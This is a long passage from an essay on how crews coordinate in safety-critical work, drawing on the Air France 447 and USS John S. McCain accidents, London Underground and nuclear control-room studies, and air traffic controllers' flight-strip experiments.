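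The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, the speed displays became unreliable, and the autopilot disconnected. The co-pilot in the right-hand seat said he had the controls, and the other acknowledged it. The pilot flying then pulled the nose up much too sharply for that altitude. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, losing speed, and in less than a minute it was outside the limits within which it could fly. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

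The BEA notes that one pilot's side-stick inputs "cannot be observed easily by the other one", and that flying at night in cloud made it harder to keep track of the aircraft's attitude. The pilot flying also never said what he was trying to make the aircraft do. Hutchins and Klausen had worried about this situation, in which one pilot can neither see the other's action nor hear the intention behind it.

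But the colleague could see on his instruments that all three altitude readings were rising, and he told the pilot flying to go down. The pilot flying agreed and lowered the nose somewhat, though not enough to stop the climb. BEA thinks the colleague probably took this to mean that the correction was under way, and went back to working out what had failed. A linked stick might have helped most at this moment, because a pilot with a hand on it could have felt that the pilot flying wasn't pushing forward for long enough.

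A linked stick would probably have made less difference afterwards. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds and the wings shook, but neither co-pilot mentioned either sign. The pilot flying may have thought the aircraft was going too fast, since his training had associated the shaking with excessive speed as well as with a stall. If his colleague thought the same, he could have felt a linked stick coming back and approved. Earlier that year, the captain of a Colgan Air turboprop pulled back when the stall warning activated, and the aircraft stalled and crashed near Buffalo, New York. The two pilots' control columns were linked, but the first officer didn't stop him.

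BEA points to the lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude, the absence of any clear message that the speed readings disagreed, and brief early stall warnings that the crew could easily take for false alarms. Crews in earlier incidents had also failed to use the procedure for unreliable speeds, and nobody had acted on that pattern. None of the causes that BEA lists concerns the side-sticks, and it does not recommend linking them. Air France 447 is therefore good evidence that separate side-sticks hide one pilot's actions from the other, but weak evidence that linking them would have saved the aircraft. Researchers could test the effect of linking better in a simulator, by asking one pilot to hold the nose slightly too high without saying so and measuring how soon the other notices with linked and separate sticks.

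The flight also illustrates other ways of losing track of a colleague. The pilot who wasn't flying changed the source of the speed shown on the other's display on his own. The original source was about to recover, so the change prolonged the false reading. By then the two pilots were already looking at different information. The speed on the left-hand display was wrong for 29 seconds, and the speed on the right-hand display was wrong for up to 61 seconds.

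Hearing the same sounds didn't help the crew either. An altitude alarm sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot's disconnection and the long stall warning. In the simulated 727, one pilot could make up for what another had missed because the two were unlikely to be distracted at the same moment, but an alarm heard throughout the cockpit distracts everyone at once.

It was also unclear who was in charge. The captain had implicitly left the less experienced co-pilot in command, but after the autopilot disconnected, leadership passed to the other co-pilot without either of them saying so. About a minute and a half into the emergency, the other co-pilot announced that he was taking the controls and took priority with his stick. The less experienced co-pilot, who had been flying, immediately took it back, and BEA could not explain why. When the captain returned, the aircraft was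 dropping fast, but its altitude was close to what it had been when he left. He couldn't see from the altimeter that the aircraft had climbed steeply and stalled in the meantime, and to find out he would have had to question two frightened colleagues who didn't understand it themselves.

A crew also has to keep track of its automatic systems. The flight director, a pair of bars on the display that show a pilot where to point the nose, disappeared and came back several times. It returned in a different mode, and nobody called out the change. BEA suspects that the bars encouraged the pilot flying to keep the nose up. Hutchins and Norman had worked on a related problem years earlier. According to UCSD, their project produced a replacement for the autopilot's control panel that showed the autopilot's current and projected behaviour in one place, and compared it with the Boeing 747-400's panel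 in a NASA simulator.

Air France later changed its rules so that the captain names a relief, who sits in the left-hand seat and monitors while the other co-pilot flies. The airline also began to introduce a decision-making method in which the co-pilot speaks before the captain decides, so that the captain hears at least one opinion that doesn't just repeat the captain's own.

### The destroyer that seemed to lose its steering

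On 21 August 2017, in a busy shipping lane near Singapore, the crew of the American destroyer *John S. McCain* lost track of which console was steering the ship. The ship turned into the path of an oil tanker, and ten of the destroyer's sailors died.

Miller, Rose and colleagues, who investigated the accident for ProPublica, report that the Navy had replaced the ship's traditional steering controls with touch-screen consoles a year earlier. The new system was supposed to let as few as three people run a bridge that might previously have held a dozen or more. A single helmsman could steer and set the speed, or the crew could move either job to another console. Sailors could control the ship from four places on the bridge and from another station at the stern. To find out which console had the steering, a sailor had to read a small box of green text on the screen, in letters slightly larger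 than ordinary typed text.

That morning, the captain saw that an inexperienced helmsman was struggling to steer and control the speed at the same time. He ordered the crew to move the speed control to the neighbouring console, called the lee helm. The ship has two propeller shafts, and a sailor had to use a menu to transfer control of them one at a time. During the transfer, the steering moved to the lee helm as well. All three sailors at the consoles denied doing anything that could have caused this, but the system's logs showed no sign of a malfunction. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that somebody had transferred the steering by mistake, probably from the lee helm.

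In the system's normal mode, sailors at both consoles have to press a button before control of the steering moves from one to the other. This works rather like a read-back, because both people must acknowledge the change. But the captain distrusted the automated functions after months of false alarms and had switched to a backup mode, which removed this safeguard while the bridge was still in use. In that mode, a console can take the steering without anyone else's agreement. The designers allowed this so that sailors elsewhere could take over without waiting for a reply if an attack destroyed the bridge.

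The gap between what the consoles were doing and what the crew believed then grew quickly:

| Time | Steering | Propellers | What the crew believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the order | Helm | Helm, with both shafts working together | The same |
| 5:20:39 | Lee helm | One shaft at each console | The steering has failed |
| Soon afterwards | Lee helm | Lee helm, with the shafts working separately | The steering has failed, and the shafts are working together |
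| 5:23:01 | Stern | Lee helm, still separate | The stern is taking over |
| Seconds later | Helm | Lee helm, still separate | The stern is taking over |
| 5:23:27 | Stern | Lee helm, still separate | The stern has the steering |

The helmsman had turned the wheel slightly each way and found that the ship didn't respond. He reported a loss of steering, as his training required, and from then on the team was looking for a fault that didn't exist. According to the findings reprinted by PassageMaker, the turn began because the ship needed some right rudder to hold its course, and nobody applied any since everyone thought the steering had failed.

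An order to slow down made the turn much sharper. The lee helmsman remembered ticking a box to make the two shafts work together, but the logs showed them still working separately. When he reduced the power, only the left shaft slowed. The right one kept driving the ship at nearly its old speed, which turned the bow more than 45 degrees to the left in just over a minute. The captain saw an indicator showing the rudders centred and couldn't understand why the ship was turning. The lee helmsman's screen showed why, but the NTSB found that no one was checking how he carried out his orders.

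The consoles also had a large red button that transferred the steering to the console where a sailor pressed it. Many of the crew believed the button sent the steering to the stern. So when an officer ordered the stern to take over, a sailor at the stern pressed the button, and a sailor on the bridge, trying to help, pressed the bridge's button and took the steering back. The sailors at the stern regained it 31 seconds before the collision. According to the NTSB, if the crew had pressed the button on the bridge as soon as the steering seemed to fail, they would have recovered it and probably missed the tanker.

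The *McCain*'s crew stood within a few steps of one another, as the *Palau*'s had, so distance doesn't explain why they couldn't correct the mistake. A physical wheel or lever is an open tool, in Hutchins's sense, but the touch screens displayed the important facts in a small area close to the person using them. The crew's interpretation also did harm. Once the crew accepted a loss of steering as the explanation, the captain and his second-in-command concentrated on the steering, which had caused so much trouble before, and gave the propellers little attention.

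The NTSB gave the design more weight than BEA had given the side-sticks, finding that the touch-screen system made the errors that led to the collision more likely. But NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* names the Navy's poor oversight as the probable cause, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. The petty officer who was supposed to train the sailors had received at most an hour of instruction himself. The written procedures on the bridge didn't explain how to transfer control between consoles. The lee helmsman in particular was also badly short of sleep. Other destroyers had used versions of the system since about 2011 without a major accident, so a well-trained crew could evidently manage with it. However, it gave a tired, poorly trained crew few chances to notice a mistake.

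### What the Navy changed

Naval Safety Command later described the crew's problem as confusion about "who had control of what". In the months after the collision, the Navy warned all its destroyers that sailors could transfer control by accident or lose track of where it was. It told captains to give steering and speed to different sailors whenever they used the system. The *McCain*'s trouble began when its captain split these jobs in heavy traffic, and the NTSB found that changing the arrangement so close to other ships increased the risk. A crew that divides the jobs beforehand doesn't need to transfer control at a dangerous moment. From late 2018, captains also had to certify that their crews knew how to transfer control.

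The Navy also decided to bring back physical throttles. Task & Purpose reports that sailors in a survey overwhelmingly preferred physical controls to touch screens, though this preference is not evidence that physical controls reduce accidents. It also reports that a review had found levers made it easier to tell whether the two propellers were turning at the same speed, which is information that people on the *McCain* needed and didn't have.

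Replacing the controls has taken much longer than issuing the instructions. The Navy planned to fit the first set of throttles in the summer of 2020, and Miller and colleagues reported that it would take seven years to convert 32 existing destroyers and equip new ones, a change that also includes simpler touch screens. In May 2023, sailors from the USS *Fitzgerald* were training on the physical throttles at a Navy laboratory in Philadelphia (Sullivan, 2023, *NSWCPD Hosts Steering and Propulsion Control System Physical Throttle Training Summit*). A destroyer crew first trained there on upgraded steering software in 2025 (Ell, 2025, *First Group of DDG-51 Arleigh Burke-class Guided-Missile Destroyer Sailors*). The physical throttles make mismatched propellers easier to spot, but crews still depend on the screens and on telling one another to know which console has the steering.

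## How do control room staff coordinate without telling each other what to do?

Staff in the control room of the London Underground's Bakerloo Line kept up with one another's work while saying little about it. Heath and Luff (1991), in *Collaborative Activity and Technological Design*, studied them through interviews, observation, and audio and video recordings. The study found that staff overheard colleagues' phone calls and noticed their glances without stopping their own work. Heath and Luff called this monitoring "surreptitious" because it left colleagues free to work.

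### Keeping the gaps even

The team consisted of two controllers, an information assistant and a trainee assistant, sitting two to a desk. The controllers managed the trains, and the assistants kept passengers informed over a public address system. All of them could see a fixed line diagram with lights showing where the trains were, and screens showing the station platforms. They also shared a paper timetable, which they used to judge how good the service was.

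A controller's main job was to manage the gaps between trains. Suppose trains should run every three minutes, but one falls four minutes behind. The gap between it and the train ahead grows to seven minutes, while the gap in front of that train is still three. If the controller holds the train ahead for two minutes, both gaps become five. Passengers who turn up at random then wait 2.5 minutes on average instead of 2.9, and the longest wait falls from seven minutes to five, but passengers on the held train lose two minutes.

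During severe disruption, the controller made temporary marks on the timetable so that the whole team could work from the same revised plan. Without these marks, one person's fix could make things worse for another. For example, if the controller decided to turn a train back early and the assistant didn't know, the assistant might tell passengers to wait for a train that would never reach them.

### An overheard call

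Suppose the controller now calls the driver of the train ahead and asks for a two-minute wait at the next station. The assistant, at the same desk, hears the request and checks the line diagram to see which stations the train hasn't reached, and the platform screens to see where people are waiting. The assistant then tells those passengers over the public address system that their train will be a couple of minutes late. The controller hasn't asked for an announcement, and may still be talking to the driver when it starts.

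This call is invented, but it follows the pattern Heath and Luff describe, in which staff worked out what was happening from a colleague's call and then made calls or announcements of their own. On the *Palau*, the bearing taker reported a number to the people who needed it, but in the Underground control room the assistant could pick up a fact from a message meant for the driver, so the controller didn't have to repeat it.

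When staff rely on overhearing, nobody confirms that they heard correctly. The driver can repeat the instruction back to the controller, but the assistant who overhears it has no reason to. If the assistant mishears "two minutes" as "ten minutes", the controller may find out only by overhearing the announcement. The announcement can therefore serve as a read-back, but by then passengers have heard the wrong figure.

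### Making your own work easy to notice

A controller who changes the timetable silently gives the assistant little to overhear. Heath and Luff found that controllers muttered numbers to themselves while reworking the timetable, which let the assistant follow their reasoning and prepare for the change before it was final. The assistant could also easily ignore the muttering, whereas a direct remark would have called for an answer.

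Heath and Luff drew on the sociologist Erving Goffman, who distinguished the main recipient of a message from other people close enough to perceive it. A controller speaking to a driver might phrase the call partly for the assistant's benefit. "Overhearing" is therefore a slightly misleading word, since the controller may well have intended the assistant to hear.

Staff used similar hints to correct one another. In one episode, a controller was on the phone and paying no attention to a crisis on the line. The assistant glanced rapidly back and forth between the line diagram and a monitor, which Heath and Luff interpret as an attempt to attract the controller's attention. Someone who notices a neighbour's head turning repeatedly towards the diagram is likely to look there too. The controller could then deal with the crisis without breaking off the call, and without the assistant openly intruding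 on the controller's job.

But an assistant who was only worried about the crisis would also have looked back and forth between the two displays, so we can't tell from one glance why this one did. A stronger test would compare many recordings to see whether assistants glance more often, or more conspicuously, when the controller hasn't noticed a problem than when the controller is already dealing with it. The captain's look at the first officer in the simulated airliner was easier to interpret because the first officer responded to it.

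To make sense of these hints, staff needed both the line diagram and what Heath and Luff call the "natural history of the day", the crises and timetable changes so far. A muttered train number means more to someone who knows that the train left the depot late and that the controller has already changed its route once. A capable assistant who arrived partway through a disrupted afternoon might therefore hear every word and still not know what to do.

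### Sociology, and what to build

Heath and Luff studied behaviour similar to that in Hutchins's work, but they wanted to explain something different. In *Collaboration and control* (1992), they took a sociological approach and aimed to describe the unspoken practices by which staff inform one another and fit their tasks together. They did not claim that the control room computes anything, so a reader can accept all their findings about muttering and glances while rejecting Hutchins's view that a crew has cognitive properties of its own.

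In the chapter *Team work* (2000), Heath and Luff also take issue with designers of software for groups. They trace much of this software to older sociological models, in which people fill formal roles and follow prescribed procedures. Control room tasks and responsibilities are laid out in detail, as these models assume, but on the Bakerloo Line the controller and the assistant divided the work flexibly and helped each other through crises. Software that sent each of them only the information their official role required would have left out much of what they used.

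Heath and Luff concluded that giving everyone a separate display would make staff less aware of one another. When a controller and an assistant share a line diagram, each can see which part the other is looking at, but with private screens the assistant can see only that the controller is looking at a screen. Many designers would have considered separate screens an improvement, since each person could arrange the information to suit their own job.

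A growing number of people needed the paper timetable, but a pencil mark changed only one copy. Heath and Luff proposed an electronic timetable that staff would write on with a pen. A colleague at the desk could still see the controller writing, and everyone else would receive the change at once. Later, software might predict the effects of a change before the controller made it. They also discussed the DigitalDesk, a desk with a camera and a projector that lets people keep working on paper while a computer tracks what they do. These were suggestions, and a trial would have to show whether pen and screen preserved the hints that staff relied on.

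### Turning the approach into a method

Most designers can't spend months in a control room before suggesting design changes. In 2006, Dominic Furniss and Ann Blandford offered them a more structured way to use Hutchins's ideas, called DiCoT (Distributed Cognition for Teamwork). They developed it by studying ambulance dispatch, where staff take emergency calls and decide which ambulance to send. DiCoT combines principles from distributed cognition with models from Contextual Inquiry, an established method in which designers observe and question people at work.

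An analyst using DiCoT describes the layout of a workplace, the flow of information through it and the artifacts people use. Applied to the Bakerloo Line control room, part of the result might look like this:

| Description | What the analyst records | A weakness it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | Controller and assistant sit together, facing one line diagram | A private screen would hide where its user is looking |
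| Information flow | The assistant learns of a delay from the controller's call to the driver | An assistant away from the desk misses it |
| Artifacts | The controller marks changes on a paper timetable | People using another copy don't see the marks |

Suppose a dispatcher is choosing between two ambulances when a crew radios to say that it will be free in ten minutes. A colleague who answers the radio can hold the message until the dispatcher has finished, as the bearing log on the *Palau* holds numbers for the plotter. But if the crew reports that a flooded road has blocked its way to a patient, the colleague should interrupt. The person acting as a buffer therefore has to know enough about dispatching to judge which messages can wait. A diagram with only an arrow from the radio to the dispatcher would leave out this judgment.

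Masci, Curzon and colleagues, including Furniss and Blandford, later combined DiCoT with PVS, a program for checking logical proofs, to study a real ambulance dispatch system. DiCoT is used to describe what staff know and do at each point, and PVS can check what follows from that description. For example, an analyst might check whether two dispatchers could ever each believe that the other had sent an ambulance, which an observer might have to wait years to see.

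Masci and colleagues combined formal analysis with fieldwork to examine hazards linked to how staff used their sources of information, and concluded that the two methods can refine each other. A proof depends on the accuracy of the description it starts from, so if the analyst never noticed that dispatchers overhear each other, the program may report a danger that a colleague would normally prevent. The program also can't show how often a possible failure will occur.

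### Reminders in nuclear control rooms

Operators in a nuclear power plant face a different problem, because much of what they need to follow happens in the machinery rather than in a colleague's phone calls. Roth's *Finishing the Interface Design* summarises a field study of two Canadian plants during normal running. One had an older control room with almost nothing but dials and other fixed instruments, and the other used somewhat more computer technology. Roth and her colleagues found that the work was closer to solving problems, though people often assume it consists of waiting for something to go wrong. Operators in both plants changed their displays to make the job easier, which the researchers called "finishing the design".

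According to *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant* (2000), the difficulty for operators was picking out relevant signs from a noisy background, rather than spotting a faint abnormality when all else was quiet. The instrument readings were rarely steady, so the operators made important information stand out, cut down on meaningless changes and created information that the designers hadn't provided.

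The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) paper *Site Visit #1*, based on interviews at another plant with a mixture of old and new technology, describes what operators do when a measurement keeps drifting back and forth across the level at which an alarm sounds. With the shift supervisor's approval, they may raise that level and record the change in writing. Suppose the alarm for a tank is set at 80 percent, and the contents hover between 79 and 81. Raising the setting to 83 stops the repeated alarms, and the next one will mean that something has changed. If the tank then starts to fill by one percentage point a minute, the warning comes three minutes later than it would have at the old setting. Without the written record, someone on the next shift may expect an alarm at 80.

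Operators at the same plant also prepared graphs for themselves. Before a small reduction in power, they might call up a graph of reactor power and adjust its range to suit the lower values they expected. This resembles an airline crew setting speed bugs before the busy part of a landing. The graphs are less durable, though. An operator can plot up to four measurements together, but if the plant isn't already storing their history, the graph starts empty, and pressing the key that refreshes the screen erases whatever has built up.

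Vicente, Roth and Mumaw (2001), in *How do operators monitor a complex, dynamic work domain?*, extended the Canadian research to a newer, computer-based control room, where they observed 11 operators for about 88 hours. The operators' strategies were much like those in the older rooms, but they usually used different actions to carry them out. *More About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations*, based on the same amount of observation, suggests that computer-based rooms require operators to know more about the interface itself. Operators in older rooms find ways to get more information from instruments that are all on the wall, while those in newer rooms have to choose a few displays from a very large number.

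At the plant that NRC visited, that number was over 1,100, and operators changed displays only 20 to 25 times in an ordinary 11-hour shift, or about once every half hour. Experienced operators left their favourite sets of displays on the screens, and tended to walk to the screen with the right button on its keyboard rather than search through menus. Walking saves time and, unlike searching through menus at one desk, may also show colleagues which part of the plant the operator is thinking about.

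These studies describe what operators do but don't measure how many mistakes their self-made reminders prevent. Operators in different control rooms invented similar reminders, which is good evidence that they find them useful. It is weaker evidence that the reminders make plants safer, because an adjustment that makes an operator's shift easier can also delay a warning.

### When everyone hears everything

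Open control rooms let staff monitor more than their own panels. In a Canadian nuclear plant that Kluge (2014) describes in *Controlling Complex Technical Systems*, the operators of four reactors share one large room without barriers, where each can see the others' panels and alarms. Such rooms can be very quiet during routine operation, but a severe failure can set off or change 500 warning signals in the first minute and more than 800 within two minutes.

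Carvalho, Santos and Vidal (2008), in *Human System Interface Design and Operators Cognitive Strategies*, watched five crews at a Brazilian nuclear plant for about 24 hours in total as they shut down and started up the reactor. The alarm system didn't account for which of these the crew was doing. When technicians began testing instruments just after a shutdown, meaningless alarms kept going off. "To be in here with this sound going off is awful!" the supervisor said. The crew could silence them only by reaching inside an equipment rack, which was against the rules. The supervisor stopped the tests after two hours. He resumed them later but gave up after another hour.

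The tests also interfered with the automatic systems, and the reactor operator said the crew couldn't tell whether equipment was stopping because of a test or a real fault. Everyone in the room could hear the alarms, but they no longer helped anyone know what was happening.

After a major event, the alarm system at the plant that NRC visited switched automatically to a mode that hid the less informative alarms, though operators could retrieve them. But operators still found the volume of alarms hard to handle during start-ups and sudden changes.

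Colleagues' voices can become a nuisance in the same way. If each person in a room spends five minutes an hour on calls, a member of a two-person team hears five minutes of a colleague's calls, but a member of a ten-person team could hear 45 minutes. Perhaps only two or three colleagues' calls would matter to them, and some calls would overlap, making the useful ones harder to follow. Heath and Luff's findings come from a team of four, so the same methods may not work for a team of forty.

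Managers of the London Underground's control room at Cobourg Street, which served two lines, installed a large glass screen to reduce the noise, but it didn't work and they later removed it. *London Underground Signalling* (2023) reports that the designers of a later control centre at Baker Street put the controller in a separate room from the operating desk. They deliberately broke with earlier policy, apparently because of experience at Cobourg Street and Earl's Court. The decision shows that people running the railway sometimes thought the drawbacks of sharing a room outweighed the benefits. It doesn't contradict Heath and Luff's findings about controllers and information assistants, because the people at the Baker Street desks operated signals.

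It is also hard to set one crew size for all control rooms. In an experiment for the NRC, four crews from the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland worked in a conventional control room setting and four in an advanced one. Crew size and plant type both affected performance, and the effect of crew size depended on the type of plant, so a crew that suits one room may be the wrong size for another. With only four crews in each setting, one unusually good crew could noticeably change the comparison.

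### Working from separate places

Staff who work apart aren't disturbed by one another's noise, but they have to tell each other things that someone nearby would have seen or heard. During the start-up that Carvalho and colleagues observed, a worker walking around the plant saw that an auxiliary tank was leaking. The tank had no alarm in the control room, and its level appeared only on a paper chart on a side panel. If the level fell too far, the reactor could shut down automatically. The worker phoned an operator, who called out to the supervisor that the water was going down and nobody knew why. The operator then asked a colleague to check the chart.

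The whole crew learned the news from one phone call because the operator repeated it aloud. The worker beside the tank couldn't overhear the discussion that followed, so if the crew had decided to refill the tank while they looked for the leak, someone would have had to call back to tell the worker.

With an electronic timetable of the kind Heath and Luff proposed, a station manager several miles away would receive each change as soon as the controller wrote it, but wouldn't hear the controller muttering beforehand or know which other changes the controller had considered. The designers could add a way to mark a change as provisional. Marking it would take deliberate effort, whereas muttering takes almost none, and the controller might not bother on a busy day.

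Digital tools can also make it harder for people in the same room to follow each other's work. In the Brazilian plant, the foreman read each step of the written procedure aloud. The operators confirmed it, acted and reported back, so anyone nearby could tell which step the crew had reached. Roth and O'Hara studied a conventional nuclear control room that was introducing computer-based procedures, along with new alarms and graphic displays. If a supervisor can read the plant's measurements in the on-screen procedure, they have less need to ask for them. That saves time and removes some chances to mishear, but colleagues no longer hear the question or the answer.

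When a spoken instruction moves to a screen, operators may no longer learn what their colleagues are doing. Testing the screens alone would not reveal this loss. Leitner and Miller (2022) explain in *Human Factors Assessment of a New Control Room System* that the final evaluation of a new Finnish reactor's control room in 2019 defined the "control room system" as the trained crew, the operating manual and the equipment. Such an evaluation can show whether operators still know what their colleagues are doing after the change.

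## Do air traffic controllers need their paper strips?

The direct way to find out whether a crew needs an artifact is to take it away, because an observer who sees the crew use it all day can easily conclude that they couldn't manage without it. In the 1990s, American researchers did this with air traffic controllers' paper *flight strips*, while other researchers who watched controllers at work were concluding that the strips were very hard to replace.

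A flight strip holds one aircraft's flight plan and the marks controllers add to it. The radar screen shows where the aircraft is now, and the strip shows where it should go next and what the controller has agreed with the pilot. Most of the controllers in these studies worked in en route centres, which manage aircraft flying between airports. A controller or a small team handles a block of airspace called a sector.

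### What controllers do with a strip

Mackay's *Is Paper Safer?* describes the strip for an Air France flight from Bordeaux to Paris Orly. A computer prints it several minutes before the aircraft reaches the sector. It shows that the aircraft is a Boeing 737 approved to fly at 31,000 feet and should pass four beacons at 13:13, 13:20, 13:26 and 13:31. The controller then adds to the strip by hand. A circle around the code for Orly makes it easy to pick out the aircraft that will soon descend. When the controller and the pilot agree on 25,000 feet, the controller writes the new altitude with a downward arrow and underlines it. A "V" over the last beacon means the pilot may fly straight there and skip the two in between.

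The strips usually sit in plastic holders, in columns beside the radar screen. Controllers also use them without writing anything. They slide a strip sideways out of its column as a reminder, or put two strips next to each other because the two aircraft may come into conflict. They run a finger down the column as they check each flight. In an airport tower, they pass or even throw a strip to the next position as the aircraft taxis towards the runway, and whoever has the strip is responsible for the aircraft.

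Controllers can also use a strip's position to show a colleague how urgent it is. A planning controller arranges incoming traffic with neighbouring sectors and sits beside a radar controller, who talks to the pilots. If a new aircraft doesn't matter yet, the planner keeps its strip out of the radar controller's view. If the aircraft will matter soon, the planner moves the strip to the edge of that view. If it is urgent, the planner lays the strip on top of the others. The radar controller can still finish talking to a pilot before looking at it.

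### The case for paper

Mackay followed one team, 9-West, for four months at the Athis-Mons centre near Paris, including nights and weekends. She took detailed notes on over 100 hours of work, almost 50 of them recorded on video. The French research centre that sponsored the study wanted to know how to help controllers move from paper to computers. By the end, Mackay was convinced that nobody knew enough about the strips to get rid of them safely.

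Several uses of paper strips seemed hard to reproduce on the screens of the time. To put a new strip in its holder, a controller has to pick it up and decide where it belongs, and so notices the new aircraft. Controllers taking over a position touched each strip and rearranged some, and rarely needed more than a minute before directing traffic. Two people could write on different strips at once. A controller could also finish a note with one hand while reaching for the telephone with the other, which is awkward with a mouse and menus.

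Paper strips also let controllers handle events that no designer had planned for. Aircraft carrying parachutists might circle for hours without a regular flight plan, so controllers wrote the details on the back of an ordinary strip. When the strip printer broke down, which was fairly common, they wrote the strips by hand.

The video clearly shows two people writing at once, but it is harder to establish that handling the strips improves a controller's memory. Mackay noticed that in very heavy traffic controllers wrote as little as possible but kept touching the strips. This suggests that touching helped them, though they could also have been doing it out of habit.

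Mackay also compared eight control rooms in France and the Netherlands, spending between a few hours and two days at each of the others. Maastricht had abolished paper strips only in its simplest sectors, despite its reputation for having abolished them entirely. A screen there displayed electronic strips, but in two days she saw only one person use them, a student taking a qualifying test. The other controllers said the electronic strips were useless because the computer arranged them automatically. Every controller kept a pad of paper, and one explained that writing something down helped her remember it even if she never reread it.

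At the Amsterdam approach centre, which guides aircraft near the airport, controllers had written on 80 percent of the roughly 50 used strips that Mackay's host gave her. The host had told her that controllers never wrote on strips anymore.

Maastricht's controllers could evidently work without paper strips, but their traffic was easier. Aircraft crossed a sector in two to five minutes on one-way routes. In the Paris sectors, aircraft stayed for 25 minutes or more, on two-way routes with up to a dozen crossing points. The private notes are also a drawback because a colleague who can read any strip may not be able to read someone else's notepad.

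### Taking the strips away

In *How Controllers Compensate for the Lack of Flight Progress Strips*, Albright, Truitt and colleagues (1996) tested 20 controllers at the Atlanta en route centre. Each worked two 25-minute simulations of a busy high-altitude sector, one with strips and one without, in varying order. Each simulation included 22 or 23 aircraft and nine requests from pilots, such as a change of altitude to avoid turbulence. Without strips, the controllers had a notepad and could still use the keyboard to call up an aircraft's flight plan on a small screen.

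| Average per session | With strips | Without strips | Reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight plans called up | 5.8 | 22.4 | Yes |
| Minutes spent watching the radar | 14.2 | 19.0 | Yes |
| Seconds to grant a pilot's request | 24.0 | 34.9 | Yes |
| Warnings of a possible conflict | 1.3 | 1.4 | No |
| Actions still to take at the end | 18.9 | 17.0 | No |

An expert watched each session and rated the controller on a standard training form. Neither these ratings nor the controllers' ratings of their own workload differed reliably.

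Without strips, the controllers called up a flight plan nearly once a minute, yet they had almost five more minutes to watch the radar because they had no strips to mark and arrange. They took 11 seconds longer to handle unexpected requests from pilots. Albright and colleagues think this was because calling up the flight plan took longer than glancing at a strip. An aircraft flying at 450 knots covers about 1.4 nautical miles in 11 seconds, which would seldom matter but might if the pilot wanted to avoid a storm.

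Eleven of the 20 controllers preferred working without strips, and nine preferred having them. Several felt they had spent less time on the radar without strips, but a researcher's stopwatch showed they had spent more. The controllers hardly used the notepad, and four wrote nothing on it.

An earlier experiment kept the strips but stopped some controllers from handling them. Vortac, Edwards and colleagues (1994), in *Automation and Cognition in Air Traffic Control*, studied 20 instructors at the academy of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control. Ten worked normally. The other ten weren't allowed to write on their strips or touch them. These strips showed only four of the usual 31 items, and the researchers had glued their holders together.

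The human factors researcher V. D. Hopkin had argued that sliding a strip out of line helps a controller remember why it needs attention. If so, the restricted group should have remembered less. When the researchers stopped the simulation and asked everyone to mark the aircraft on a blank map, the restricted group placed 75 percent of them and the normal group 63 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

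The restricted group, who couldn't touch their strips, did reliably better at remembering requests that had to wait. Three times, a pilot asked for something before the aircraft had entered the sector, so the controller had to tell the pilot to stand by and then return to the request later. The restricted group granted more of these requests, perhaps because they had less other work to do. This is consistent with the slower answers in Atlanta, because the controllers there had to look up information before they could agree to a request, while the instructors mainly had to remember that someone had asked, and they could still see the aircraft's route and altitude.

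Restricting the strips may also have done some harm. At the end of the first session, the restricted group had about one more route change left to make than the normal group, which Vortac and colleagues suggest could be due to the unfamiliar arrangement. In another test, controllers drew the paths they expected aircraft to take and then went back to work. The restricted group had foreseen 16 of the 20 turns it later ordered, compared with 14 of 27 for the normal group. The restricted group may have planned better, or the normal group may have been quicker to see when a plan needed changing.

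### One job, several ways to do it

The Atlanta controllers' adjustment fits the idea that different combinations of people and tools can do the same task, just as there are several ways to work out a ship's speed. A controller deciding whether an aircraft may climb needs to know its route and what other traffic is nearby. A controller with strips looks along a rack that somebody has kept up to date, while one without them asks the computer for one flight plan at a time. The decision can be just as good without strips, but the controller writes less, types more, and takes longer to handle unexpected events.

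This idea could be misused to explain any result. If controllers do worse without strips, one can conclude that the strips were part of the system, and if they do just as well, that the system reorganised itself. The idea is more useful if it predicts when a crew will cope. For instance, a crew should be able to replace an artifact only if the same information exists elsewhere and people can get it in time.

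An experiment in Minneapolis supports this prediction. For *Reduced Flight Progress Strips in En Route ATC Mixed Environments*, Durso, Truitt and colleagues (1998) had 20 pairs of controllers work 50-minute simulations with ordinary strips and with smaller ones that left out some information. Radar covered only part of their airspace. The screen couldn't show a measured position for aircraft outside radar range, so the controllers relied more on the strips for those aircraft.

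With the small strips, expert observers saw no reliable change in how well the pairs kept radar-tracked aircraft apart. But for aircraft outside radar coverage, the observers' critical comments on separation rose from an average of 0.55 to 1.20 a session for the radar controller, and from 0.15 to 0.75 for the partner. The designers had also removed some times that, for flights arriving from Canada, appeared nowhere else on the strip.

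The pairs did little to make up for what they had lost. They called up flight plans about as often as before, and the only reliable change was that radar controllers pointed at the radar screen more. Durso and colleagues suggest that the controllers saw no reason to change how they worked because they hadn't noticed their work getting worse. They rated their own performance about the same with either size of strip.

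The small strips had other faults that make the result harder to interpret. Many controllers found their grey shading, which replaced the red on ordinary strips, hard to read. The strips also arrived late, because the researchers had to make each one from a full-sized strip during the session. The study is therefore better evidence against that design than against small strips in general. The comparison between the two groups of aircraft is still informative, since the same faults affected the strips for both.

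### Weighing the experiments against the fieldwork

The Atlanta experiment left out much of what Mackay thought strips were good for. Each controller worked alone, so nobody needed to pass a strip across or place one where a colleague would see it. Some of the controllers remarked on the missing partner. The academy's instructors worked alone too, though the researchers asked them without warning to brief a replacement. Those with restricted strips covered 80 percent of the points about traffic and the others covered 74 percent, a difference that was again not reliable. This tested only what the departing controller said, so it doesn't show whether a newcomer could take over within a minute by looking through the strips.

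The equipment also did not fail. The Atlanta controllers managed without strips by requesting flight plans from a computer. If the computer had stopped working, they would have lost access to those plans, while a controller with paper strips would still have had every plan on the desk.

The sessions were also far too short to reveal rare mistakes. The 20 sessions without strips lasted a little over eight hours in total. If removing strips caused one extra serious mistake in every 1,000 hours, the chance of seeing even one in Atlanta would have been less than 1 percent. More common problems could have gone unnoticed too. The expert judged one controller in 20 unsatisfactory at keeping aircraft apart with strips, and one in 20 without. If the true risk had doubled from one session in 20 to one in ten, a study of this size would probably have missed it.

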